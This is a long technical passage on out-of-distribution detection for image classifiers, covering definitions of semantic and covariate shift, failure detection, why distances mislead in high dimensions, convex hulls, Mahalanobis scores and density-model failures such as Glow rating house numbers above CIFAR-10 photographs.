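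The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes. It is a good test of whether detectors can flag a new class when little else has changed, but it has no animal or plant classes, so a detector's score on it is little evidence of how it would perform on fur seals.

### Is novelty a matter of degree?

Long and colleagues think these attempts to clean up the boundary are misguided. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains one at a time leaves no heap. Similarly, they argue, nobody can define exactly how different an image must be from the training data to count as OOD. Filtering by hand takes a lot of work and adds the biases of whoever does it. They would rather measure how far each image has shifted than ask whether it is OOD.

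Their measure uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. They split CLIP's feature vector for each image into two halves, one for the subject and one for the style. The subject half's distance from similar images in ImageNet-1K measures semantic shift, and the style half's distance measures covariate shift. They sorted the images of ImageNet-21K into eight levels of each shift. The semantic levels range from subspecies of known animals at the low end to things like gaskets at the high end.

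Most of their own examples of misleading labels have definite answers, unlike the question of when a heap stops being a heap as grains are removed one at a time. All pastry dough is dough, and a photograph of an athlete in a T-shirt shows a T-shirt. A viola is not a violin, even if a photograph doesn't show which it is. Better labels or more information would settle all of these cases.

The sorites argument works better when the images can change gradually, as when a 0 gains a tail and becomes a Q. The argument also applies to covariate shift. If we slowly fade a 7 from pale on dark to dark on pale, no particular shade of grey marks the point where it leaves the training distribution.

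A vague boundary still leaves clear cases. Nobody can say how many grains make a heap, but a truckload is a heap and a single grain isn't. A K with ordinary proportions is clearly not a digit, and an aeroplane is neither a cat nor a dog. A detector that accepts these images as in-distribution is wrong wherever the boundary lies. The sorites argument is a good reason not to read much into errors on borderline images, but it does little to justify giving up the distinction between known and new classes.

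Long and colleagues don't entirely give it up either. To compute an AUROC, they treat each of their subsets as OOD, including those with the least semantic shift. A detector that accepts a subspecies of a known animal still scores lower, although readers can now see at which level of semantic shift this happens.

Their measure also relies on CLIP instead of the researchers' judgement. They call CLIP a "referee" that can measure the shifts fairly because it has presumably seen similar images in training, though they acknowledge that its text and image features do not match up perfectly. CLIP may well rate a viola as very close to a violin, even though the difference would matter to someone cataloguing an orchestra's instruments.

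A deployed system has to do something with each image. Hodge and colleagues, writing about autonomous vehicles and robots, say that a detector must at least classify each input as ID or OOD, and should ideally give an uncertainty score as well. Even if the score varies by degrees, the system still has to decide whether to slow the vehicle down.

The system can decide when to refer a character to a clerk without a precise boundary between concepts. Suppose that misreading a character costs 20 times as much as having a clerk read it. The system should then refer the character whenever the chance of misreading it is above 1 in 20. This threshold depends only on the two costs, so it would stay the same even if people never agreed on when a 0 becomes a Q. The difficulty is estimating the chance of a misreading, especially for images unlike anything in the training data.

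### Four definitions of semantic shift

Researchers also disagree about what makes a shift semantic. Most, including Yang and colleagues, define it by disjoint labels. Lu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, similarly describes the task as finding test samples "outside the training category space".

Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" for any change in the distribution of labels, including label shift, concept shift and new classes. A narrower definition would count only concept shift, in which P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same.

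Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, define semantic and covariate shift without labels. They blur each image to get its low-frequency part, which contains the broad shapes and brightness, and subtract this from the original to get the high-frequency part, which contains the fine detail. In a semantic shift, the distribution of the low-frequency parts changes, but the high-frequency parts depend on them in roughly the same way. In a covariate shift, the low-frequency parts keep roughly the same distribution, but the high-frequency parts depend on them differently.

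These definitions disagree even about simple cases. The table shows which changes would meet the main condition of each one:

| Change | Disjoint labels | P(y\|x) changes, P(x) does not | Low-frequency content changes | Any change in the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters such as K appear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7s become more common | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A hooked stroke now means 1 instead of 7 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
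| All digits appear in inverted colours | No | No | Yes | No |

The definition based on P(y|x) is a poor fit for detection because it requires P(x) to stay the same. The images then have the same distribution as before, and so do the scores of any detector that uses only the images, which gives it an AUROC of 0.5. The definition also excludes the K, because new letters change P(x).

The frequency definition is practical because engineers can apply it to unlabelled images. Viviers and colleagues wanted to detect sensor faults, which often show up as noise or other changes in fine detail. But frequency is only a rough substitute for meaning. Inverting an image of a 7 turns it from mostly dark to mostly pale, which is a large low-frequency change, but the digit is still a 7. Viviers and colleagues also want their detector to catch changes in contrast as a kind of covariate shift, although these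 alter the low-frequency part of the image too.

The broadest definition makes sense for safety engineers, who have to recheck a system whenever its conditions change. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a hospital cleaning robot that becomes a delivery robot. It works in the same building but will come across different things in different proportions. But for a digit classifier, this definition puts an envelope full of 7s in the same category as a letter of the alphabet, although the classifier should reject only the letter.

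Defining new classes by disjoint labels gives the most useful answers in the table, since it picks out only the inputs for which the classifier has no correct output. But this definition depends on the names someone chose for the classes, so it works well only if classes with different names don't overlap.

### Counting the model's errors instead

Another proposal is to forget about classes and reject whatever the classifier gets wrong. Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, put it formally. For a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ with correct label $y$, they define

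$$z = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } f(x) = y \\ -1 & \text{if } f(x) \neq y \end{cases}$$

The detector should accept images that the network classifies correctly ($z = +1$) and reject those it misclassifies ($z = -1$). An inverted 7 is acceptable if the network classifies it as a 7. An ordinary 7 that the network classifies as a 1 should be rejected, even though it comes from the training distribution. This goal is usually called failure detection.

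The best argument for it is that classifiers differ so much in how well they handle covariate shift. Averly and Chao compared a standard network, ResNet50, with a version trained by the CLIP method:

| Images of known classes | ResNet50 correct | CLIP version correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New photographs collected in a similar way | 72.4% | 59.5% |
| Art, toys and other renditions | 36.2% | 60.6% |
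| Sketches | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| Photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong | 0.0% | 22.8% |

Accepting all the sketches would let through many errors from either network, and rejecting them all would discard the quarter to a third that the networks classified correctly. For the last group, rejecting everything is exactly right for ResNet50 but would discard correct classifications from the CLIP version, so no rule based on the images alone could be right for both networks.

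Failure detection also allows a stricter threshold, because images from known classes tend to score lower when the classifier gets them wrong. If the detector only has to accept 95% of the correctly classified images, it can use a higher threshold and reject more images from new classes. Averly and Chao found that, with all five scores they tested, this lowered the share of new-class images accepted.

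The proposal settles how to treat the inverted 7 but not the difficult labels, because it still depends on the label set. It counts every image from a new class as an error, so someone still has to decide whether pastry dough is a new class before deciding whether "dough" is an error for a picture of it. Whether "dog" is wrong for the cat or close enough still depends on what the classifier is for.

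It also makes the boundary depend on the classifier. Viviers and colleagues object that each model gets its own criteria for rejecting data, even on the same dataset. If an engineer retrains the digit classifier to recognize inverted digits, those images go from OOD to ID even though they haven't changed. This is fine for avoiding errors, but not for detecting a camera fault. A prediction that is correct by chance also counts as a success, so an inverted 7 may be "in-distribution" for a network that can't reliably recognize inverted digits.

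People who want to discover new classes, for example to collect training data for them, lose the most. Suppose a digit classifier is given 1,000 digits and 5 letters, and misclassifies 2% of the digits. A perfect failure detector rejects 20 digits and 5 letters, so only a fifth of the rejected images are new. A perfect new-class detector rejects only the 5 letters. Even though the failure detector made no mistakes, someone still has to go through the 25 images to find the letters.

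Real detectors make this worse, because many of them measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is different from being unsure whether the image belongs to a known class at all. A sloppy digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 makes a classifier very unsure, but it is still a digit. A classifier of cars and trucks may confidently label a dog "truck" if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars. Someone searching for new classes among the images the classifier is least confident about would therefore find many ambiguous examples of known classes, and might miss images of new classes that were labeled confidently.

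The choice of goal can also change which detector looks best. On ImageNet-OOD, Yang and colleagues found that the maximum logit beat maximum softmax probability by 0.7 points of AUROC at finding new classes, but lost to it by 2.8 points at finding errors. The maximum logit gave higher scores to images of known classes that the classifier had got wrong, which helps a detector that should accept every known class and hurts one that should reject every error. It was no better at giving new classes low scores.

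## Why does distance in high-dimensional space not follow meaning?

A detector has to compute its score from the image, whether it is meant to find new classes or errors. It can measure how far the image is from the training images and reject it if the distance is large. For a detector trained on digits, this works only if letters are usually farther from the training images than new images of digits are, and in raw pixels they often aren't.

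### Counting pixels

A 28 by 28 image is a point with 784 coordinates, one for the brightness of each pixel. The Euclidean distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixels. If every pixel is either 0 or 1, each pixel that differs adds 1 to the sum, so the distance is the square root of the number of pixels that differ.

A 0 drawn as a rectangular outline 20 pixels high and 14 wide, with a stroke two pixels thick, uses 120 pixels of ink. Adding a tail two pixels wide and six long turns it into a Q.

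| Change to the 0 | Pixels changed | Distance from the original | Still a 0? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add the tail of a Q | 12 | 3.5 | No |
| Move it one pixel sideways | 72 | 8.5 | Yes |
| Thicken the outside by one pixel | 72 | 8.5 | Yes |
| Erase it completely | 120 | 11.0 | No |
| Move it two pixels sideways | 144 | 12.0 | Yes |
| Invert the colours | 784 | 28.0 | Yes |

The Q is the closest of the six images to the original. A 0 shifted by two pixels is farther from the original than a blank image is, so any distance threshold that accepts the shifted 0 also accepts the blank image and the Q.

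Adding training images only partly helps. If the training set contains this 0 at every position, the moved 0 has an exact match, but the Q is still only 3.5 away from the 0 that matches it except for the tail. To reject the Q without rejecting ordinary 0s, the detector needs a training image less than 3.5 away from almost every 0 that anyone writes. MNIST's centring removes most of the sideways movement, but the 0s still differ in slant, width and thickness.

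Classifiers trained on labelled letters also have trouble with short strokes. The small network in *A Sobel-Gradient MLP Baseline for Handwritten Character Recognition* confused I with L 408 times and G with Q 176 times. These two pairs account for 38% of its errors. According to the paper, the marks that distinguish the letters in each pair cover few pixels, so they have little effect compared with the shared outline.

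A better network has the same problem. Nouri (2026), in *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition*, trained a convolutional network that labelled 95.6% of the letters correctly. It confused I with L 344 times and G with Q 137 times, and together these made up over half of its errors. Nouri then retrained it with an extra penalty for placing the most confused pairs too close together. The I/L errors fell to 334, but the G/Q errors rose to 145.

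Although there are many I/L errors, they are weaker evidence about small strokes than the G/Q errors. A capital I and a lowercase l can be identical, while G and Q usually differ by a short tail or cross-stroke.

### How irrelevant coordinates drown out a signal

The tail of a Q changes a few coordinates out of 784, while all the others vary for reasons unrelated to the class. To see how much this matters in a simplified model, suppose ID inputs have $d$ independent coordinates, each following a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). OOD inputs are the same except that one coordinate has a mean of 3. The shifted coordinate isn't known in advance, so the detector rejects inputs whose squared distance from the ID mean, $D = \sum_i x_i^2$, is large.

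For an ID input, each $x_i^2$ has mean 1 and variance $E[x_i^4] - 1 = 3 - 1 = 2$. The sum of all $d$ terms, $D$, therefore has mean $d$ and variance $2d$.

For an OOD input, the shifted coordinate is $3 + z$, where $z$ is standard normal, and its square is $9 + 6z + z^2$. This square has a mean of 10 and a variance of $36 + 2 = 38$, because $z$ and $z^2$ are uncorrelated. Adding the squares of the other $d - 1$ coordinates gives $D$ a mean of $d + 9$ and a variance of $2d + 36$.

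The AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input has a larger $D$ than a random ID input. The difference between the two has a mean of 9 and a variance of $4d + 36$. Treating it as normal, which is reasonable for a sum of many terms, gives

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{9}{\sqrt{4d + 36}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

| Score | Coordinates | AUROC |
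| --- | --- | --- |
| The shifted coordinate alone | 1 | 0.98 |
| Squared distance | 10 | 0.85 |
| Squared distance | 100 | 0.67 |
| Squared distance | 784 | 0.56 |

The shift is equally large in every row. A detector that uses only the shifted coordinate compares $3 + z$ with another standard normal variable, so its AUROC is $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.98, however many other coordinates there are. The squared distance sums over all the coordinates, and each irrelevant one adds noise. High dimension therefore makes detection worse because the detector isn't given the direction of the shift.

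If the detector instead scores each input by its most extreme coordinate, the AUROC rises only to about 0.65, because the largest of 784 standard normal values is usually already above 3.

High dimension can make a shift easier to detect if the shift affects many coordinates. For a shift of total length $r$, in any direction, the formula for the AUROC becomes $\Phi(r^2/\sqrt{4d + 4r^2})$. Moving all 784 coordinates by just 0.3 gives $r^2 \approx 71$ and an AUROC of 0.89. The squared distance can therefore detect a slight change everywhere much better than a large change in one place. In an image, a change in lighting (a covariate shift) affects every pixel, while the tail that turns an O into a Q (a semantic shift) affects only one corner. Real pixels are not independent normal variables, but the squared distance is probably more sensitive to covariate shift there too.

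Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021) prove the general rule in *The Curse Revisited*. They add independent noise to every coordinate of a point, a near neighbour and a far neighbour. The chance that the near neighbour still looks nearer falls to one half if the gap between the two squared distances grows more slowly than $\sqrt{d}$, and rises to one if the gap grows faster. In the example above, the gap stays at 9 while the noise grows like $\sqrt{d}$, so the AUROC falls towards 0.5.

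### Distance concentration

The best-known problem with distance in high dimensions is that all distances become nearly equal. The standard source is Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, who were studying database searches. Let $D_d$ be the distance between a random query and a random data point in $d$ dimensions. Their theorem says that if, for some fixed power $p > 0$,

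$$\lim_{d \to \infty} \operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{D_d^p}{E[D_d^p]}\right) = 0$$

then for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that the farthest data point is at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times as far away as the nearest one tends to 1. The theorem assumes that the number of data points stays fixed and that the query is independent of them.

Standard normal data meet the condition, because the squared distance between two such points has mean $2d$ and variance $8d$. Its relative variance is therefore $8d/(2d)^2 = 2/d$, which shrinks to zero as the dimension $d$ grows. In 300 dimensions, the typical distance should be about $\sqrt{600}$, or 24.5. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) plots 10,000 such distances, and most are near 25 and none is below 20.

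The coordinates don't have to be independent. Beyer and colleagues give an example that meets the condition in which every coordinate is correlated with every other. They also simulated a million uniformly distributed points. In one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest. In ten dimensions, that ratio had fallen by a factor of about a million, and in 20 dimensions it was 4.

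Concentration alone doesn't make distance useless for detecting OOD inputs. In the example with 784 normal coordinates, nearly all ID inputs are about 28 from the mean, and their distances have a standard deviation of 0.7. OOD inputs would be easy to spot if they fell well outside this narrow band. But a shift of 3 in one coordinate only moves the typical distance from 28 to 28.16.

Hinneburg, Aggarwal and Keim (2000), in *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?*, pointed out that the theorem is about the ratio of distances, not their difference. As the dimension $d$ increases, the expected gap between the farthest and nearest points approaches a constant for Euclidean distance, but grows like $\sqrt{d}$ for Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. They concluded that both distances may still reveal something useful about the data.

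But a wider gap doesn't necessarily make a better detector. In the same example, replacing the squared distance with the Manhattan distance lowers the AUROC from 0.56 to about 0.54. The gap widens because the irrelevant coordinates contribute more variation, which doesn't help find the shifted coordinate. Vandaele and colleagues similarly found that distances can concentrate while the order of the neighbours stays correct, so the amount of concentration is not a reliable measure of whether distances are informative.

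The theorem doesn't apply to some data. If each point's coordinates are all equal, the points lie on a diagonal line, and adding coordinates doesn't change which point is nearest. Beyer and colleagues also generated points on a flat plane in up to 100 dimensions, and the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest stayed about the same as for ordinary two-dimensional data. The points on the plane have an intrinsic dimension of two, which means that two variables are enough to describe them.

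Neighbouring pixels in an image tend to have similar values, and *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) reports that dependence between coordinates slows the concentration of distances. Distances between 784-pixel images of digits therefore concentrate less than they would if the pixels were independent, though it is hard to say how much less.

Distance remains partly informative when data are clustered. If the query falls inside a tight cluster, the points in that cluster are clearly nearer than the rest. Which of them is nearest means little, but classification can still work because the whole cluster may share a label. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that classifiers based on several nearest neighbours are still reasonably accurate in high dimensions.

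This exception depends on the query landing in a cluster. Beyer and colleagues warn that otherwise the theorem applies to the choice of the nearest cluster. A new 7 should land among the 7s, but a K may not land in any cluster of digits, so the digit nearest to it may mean very little. A detector only has to measure whether the K is unusually far from all the digits, not identify the nearest one. It can still work if digits within a cluster are much closer to each other than to the K.

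### Why "inside the training data" is not a usable definition

Another approach is to count an input as ID if it lies between training inputs. The usual way to make this precise is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun define a model as interpolating when a new input lies in the convex hull of the training set and extrapolating when it lies outside. They argue that in more than about 100 dimensions, new inputs almost never lie inside the hull, even when they come from the training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already made much the same point in an appendix.

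In the normal example, a new ID point in 784 dimensions lies about 28 from the mean. How far each training point extends from the mean in that direction follows a standard normal distribution, so the largest value among 60,000 points is only about 4. No weighted average of the training points can extend farther than that, so the new point is far outside their convex hull.

More data would not realistically help. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that about $2^{d/2}/d$ training points are needed when points are spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball. For 784 dimensions, that is about $10^{115}$. By the same formula, 60,000 points are enough for about 42 dimensions, though this is only a rough estimate because the theorem is a limit for large $d$.

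Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took features from a ResNet-18 network trained on ImageNet, picked some of its 512 feature coordinates at random, and counted how many test images fell inside the training hull:

| Dataset | 10 coordinates | 20 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

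A detector that accepted only inputs inside the hull would therefore reject nearly all ordinary test images. It would also accept some inputs it should reject, such as a pixel-by-pixel blend of two training digits, which always lies in the hull.

A new point can be outside the convex hull of the training data and still be close to training points, so a network that extrapolates in this sense isn't necessarily going far beyond what it has seen. On a circle, for example, a new point is always outside the hull of the others, even if it has a close neighbour on each side. The circle has an intrinsic dimension of one but curves through two dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues found that the number of training points needed for the hull to be likely to contain a new point depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, so a low intrinsic dimension doesn't help if the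 data curve through many dimensions.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) objects that the hull should be computed in a space that follows such curves. He trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then used an autoencoder to compress the 128 numbers in each classifier's last hidden layer. Eight numbers, or even four, were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy. In these small spaces, nearly all test images fell inside the training hull.

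Compression can also create this result artificially. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight common methods. In the plots, many corners appeared surrounded by others. Bonnasse-Gahot's method guards against this by requiring the compressed numbers to support accurate classification, but only for familiar images. An autoencoder trained on digits also turns a letter K into four or eight numbers, which could easily fall inside the hull of the digits. His experiments did not include unfamiliar classes.

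Bonnasse-Gahot's other objection, which is more useful for detection, is that whether an image was inside the hull predicted the classifier's errors much less reliably than its distance to the nearest training image. He could test this with images represented by 16 numbers because about half the test images then fell inside the hull. Images inside the hull but far from any training image were more likely to be misclassified, while images just outside it but close to a training image were usually classified correctly.

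The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Balestriero and colleagues also conclude that being inside the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model performs, and call for better geometric definitions. An input's distance from the hull may still be informative. Crabbé and colleagues scored patients by their distance from the closest weighted average of a reference group, which is the distance to the group's convex hull, and this score helped identify the British patients. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires significant extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space, but also describes the extent of that extrapolation as limited.

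### Repairing the distance

If pixel distance exaggerates harmless changes, one remedy is to discount them. Simard, LeCun and Denker (1992), in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, did this for handwritten characters with the tangent distance. For each image $x$, they work out how the pixels change under a tiny shift, rotation or other harmless transformation, and store these changes as the columns of a matrix $T_x$. The distance then lets both images move along these directions before comparing them:

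$$D(x, x') = \min_{a,\, b} \lVert (x + T_x a) - (x' + T_{x'} b) \rVert$$

A slightly shifted 0 can be moved almost back onto the original, so the distance between them becomes small. Small shifts and rotations can't give a 0 the tail of a Q, so most of the distance between a 0 and a Q remains.

Another option is optimal transport, which measures how much ink has to move, and how far, to turn one image into another. Moving a 0 sideways by one pixel gives a small distance by this measure, although it changes 72 pixels. *The Monge-Kantorovich Optimal Transport Distance for Image Comparison* (2018) compares such a measure with Euclidean and tangent distance, and notes that tangent distance gives excellent results on character recognition.

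The tangent distance works only if someone knows in advance which changes are harmless. It also relies on the changes being small, so it doesn't help with an inverted 7. It can't allow unlimited rotation, because that would turn a 6 into a 9. It also doesn't help with every task. *Generalized Laplacian in Spectral Seriation on Manifold Data* (2026) tested the tangent distance on photographs taken at different angles of rotation. It helped some methods put the photographs in the right order but made their estimates of when each was taken worse.

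Another remedy is to measure distance in only some of the coordinates. In the normal example, choosing the right ones would raise the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.98. Hinneburg and colleagues choose a separate set for each query, favouring coordinates in which the data cluster tightly around it. This is sensible for finding similar items, but it could make new classes harder to detect. If a K differs from the digits in a few coordinates, no digits cluster around it in those coordinates, so the method would tend to leave them out.

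Class labels can also guide the choice of distance. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes a distance that first evens out the variation within classes, then gives more weight to directions in which the class averages differ. For a digit classifier, these directions separate the digits from one another, but they may not capture the tail that distinguishes a Q from a 0. Learned features can have the same weakness.

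### Estimating the covariance

The Mahalanobis score gets its weights from a covariance matrix estimated from the training data. This matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ separate entries, or about 308,000 for 784 pixels and 2.1 million for the 2,048 features of a large network. Unless there are more training examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse and the score can't be computed without some adjustment.

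Mahalanobis distance can mislead even when there are more training points than dimensions. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, drew 5,000 training points from a standard normal distribution in 2,000 dimensions and estimated the covariance from them. New points from the same distribution were much farther from the fitted model than the training points were. By a standard formula, the typical distance is about 58 for new points and 45 for training points. By chance, the training points vary unusually little in some directions, so the estimated variance there is too small and the distance magnifies the deviations of new points.

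By one estimate, an OOD input must be more than 62 from the model to stand out from new ID points. With 20,000 training points, this threshold falls to 50. When OOD data was shifted by 8 along one axis, 5,000 training points were too few to distinguish it from new ID data.

The poor estimate of the covariance, which Maciejewski and colleagues blame for the failure, explains only part of it. With $r = 8$ and $d = 2{,}000$, the earlier formula gives an AUROC of about 0.76 for a detector that uses the true covariance. A similar calculation for a covariance estimated from 5,000 points gives about 0.71. The 1,999 irrelevant coordinates cause most of the shortfall from 1, and more training data would not remove that part.

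Estimation error matters more when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions. In another of their simulations, with two clusters of 1,000 points each in 2,000 dimensions, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of about 0.5. The local outlier factor stayed above 0.8. It compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours, and needs no covariance matrix. With 10,000 points per cluster, the Mahalanobis score performed nearly as well as the local outlier factor.

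There are two common ways to reduce the number of quantities to estimate. The detector can use one covariance matrix for all classes, or it can ignore correlations and estimate only the variance of each coordinate. Maciejewski and colleagues compared these on the features of two trained networks, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that don't overlap with CIFAR-10's, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. These are the AUROCs:

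| Training data, OOD data | Euclidean | Variances only | Shared covariance | Covariance per class | Local outlier factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 78.2% | 85.9% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 93.0% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 65.7% | 69.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 75.2% | 85.9% | 81.8% | 81.3% | 83.5% |

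No method is best in every row. Plain Euclidean distance is the best or nearly the best in the first three rows and the worst in the last. The shared covariance is estimated from far more data than the per-class covariances, yet it does worse than they do whenever both datasets are CIFAR photographs, so estimation error can't be the whole explanation here either. A covariance matrix describes how the known classes vary, and a new class need not differ from them in the directions where they vary little.

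## Can a model of the training data's density find the boundary?

The Mahalanobis score is already a simple density model. If a class's features follow a normal distribution, the log density at any point is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean, so rejecting distant points is the same as rejecting points of low density. A more flexible model could learn the density p(x) of the training images even though real images don't form an oval cloud. A detector could then reject any input with low p(x). This method needs no class labels or examples of letters. A K should get a low density because the training set contains nothing like it.

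The idea goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop, but for a long time nobody had a good density model for images. By 2018, neural networks could both generate realistic images and compute densities for them, so researchers could test the idea on images.

### The result that upset the idea

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested three kinds of density model. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities together. A variational autoencoder gives an approximate density. Glow is a normalising flow, an invertible function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a vector of the same size. Training adjusts $f$ so that these vectors roughly follow a standard normal distribution $p_Z$, and the density of an image is then

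$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

The last term measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$.

They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 photographs and another on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They gave both models images from other datasets and reported the results in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so lower numbers mean higher density.

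| Glow trained on | Its own test images | Unfamiliar images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images higher densities. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value means a typical house-number image had about $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical photograph. A detector that rejected images with low densities would reject the photographs first, and its AUROC would be below 0.5.

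The whole range of house-number scores was higher, so a few odd images did not cause the effect. PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder behaved the same way, and stopping training early did not fix the problem. When Glow was trained on house numbers instead, it did not give CIFAR-10 photographs higher densities. Montazeran and Köthe (2025) replicated the failure with Glow in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*.

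House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in both class and appearance, so the models missed a semantic shift and a covariate shift at once.

### Why the densest point can be a strange one

One possible explanation is that a region can have high density but low probability. A region's probability is its density multiplied by its volume, and in high dimensions the volumes of regions differ enormously.

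The density of the standard normal distribution in 784 dimensions is highest at the origin, where it is about $10^{170}$ times the density of a typical sample. Yet nearly all samples lie about 28 units from the origin, because the region near it has so little volume. Halving the distance to 14 units multiplies the density by about $10^{128}$ but divides the enclosed volume by about $10^{236}$. The thin shell that contains nearly all the samples is called the distribution's typical set.

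If images behave like this, a low-density threshold flags only inputs outside the shell. Suppose the OOD inputs are also normally distributed but with a slightly smaller standard deviation, 0.9 in each coordinate. They lie about 25 units from the origin, inside the shell, and have higher densities than in-distribution inputs. Ranking inputs by density gives an AUROC of about 0.002, while ranking them by how close their density is to the usual value gives about 0.996.

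Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test. For a batch of $M$ images, it calculates

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \left| -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(x_m) - H \right|$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training images. The test rejects the batch if $\hat{\epsilon}$ is larger than it usually is for batches of held-out training data, so a density can be too high as well as too low. These are some of the shares of unfamiliar batches that it rejected:

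| Model and training data | Unfamiliar images | 2 per batch | 10 per batch | 25 per batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Autoencoder, Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The test also rejected between 1% and 5% of familiar batches, so the 1% for PixelCNN means it detected nothing. PixelCNN gave typeface characters almost exactly the same range of densities as clothing, so no test that uses only the density can separate them. With the variational autoencoder, the test could tell the same two datasets apart.

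The test works much better on batches because averaging reduces random variation and so reveals small shifts in the mean. But a mail sorter has to decide about one character at a time. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, object that real inputs rarely arrive in batches that are entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar. If one character in ten is a letter, the batch's average depends mostly on the digits.

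The test also did badly when little changed except the classes. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it rejected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. This is probably because both sets contain small photographs of similar objects, so their densities are similar too. Nalisnick and colleagues call the result unsurprising because they take CIFAR-10 to be a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two sets have no classes in common.

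This happens in the earlier example, where one coordinate out of 784 is shifted by 3. The shift barely changes the distance from the origin, so the typicality test has an AUROC of only about 0.51.

### Simple images and small penalties

The bits per dimension also suggest a more ordinary explanation, that some images are easier to predict than others. They measure roughly how long a message must be to record an image in a code designed for the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained Glow on SVHN itself, and that model needed 2.057 bits per dimension for new house numbers. The CIFAR-10 model needed 2.389, so unfamiliarity added only 0.33 bits. CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.464 bits even from their own model, 1.41 more than house numbers needed from theirs. This difference in complexity is much larger than the 0.33 bits added by unfamiliarity, so the CIFAR-10 model still assigns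 house numbers a higher density than photographs.

The same holds for digits and clothing. A model trained on MNIST encoded digits in 1.262 bits. The model trained on clothing used 0.57 bits more for digits because they were unfamiliar, but clothing inherently required 1.70 bits more than digits.

Several proposed fixes therefore correct for complexity. Kirichenko and colleagues describe two of them. Serrà and colleagues adjust the density by a measure of the image's complexity, and Ren and colleagues compare the density with that of a separate model of image backgrounds.

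But complexity doesn't explain why the penalty is so small. If CIFAR-10's true distribution could never produce a house number, the density at any image of one would be zero. A perfect code would then have no codeword for that image, and the penalty would be infinite however simple the image was.

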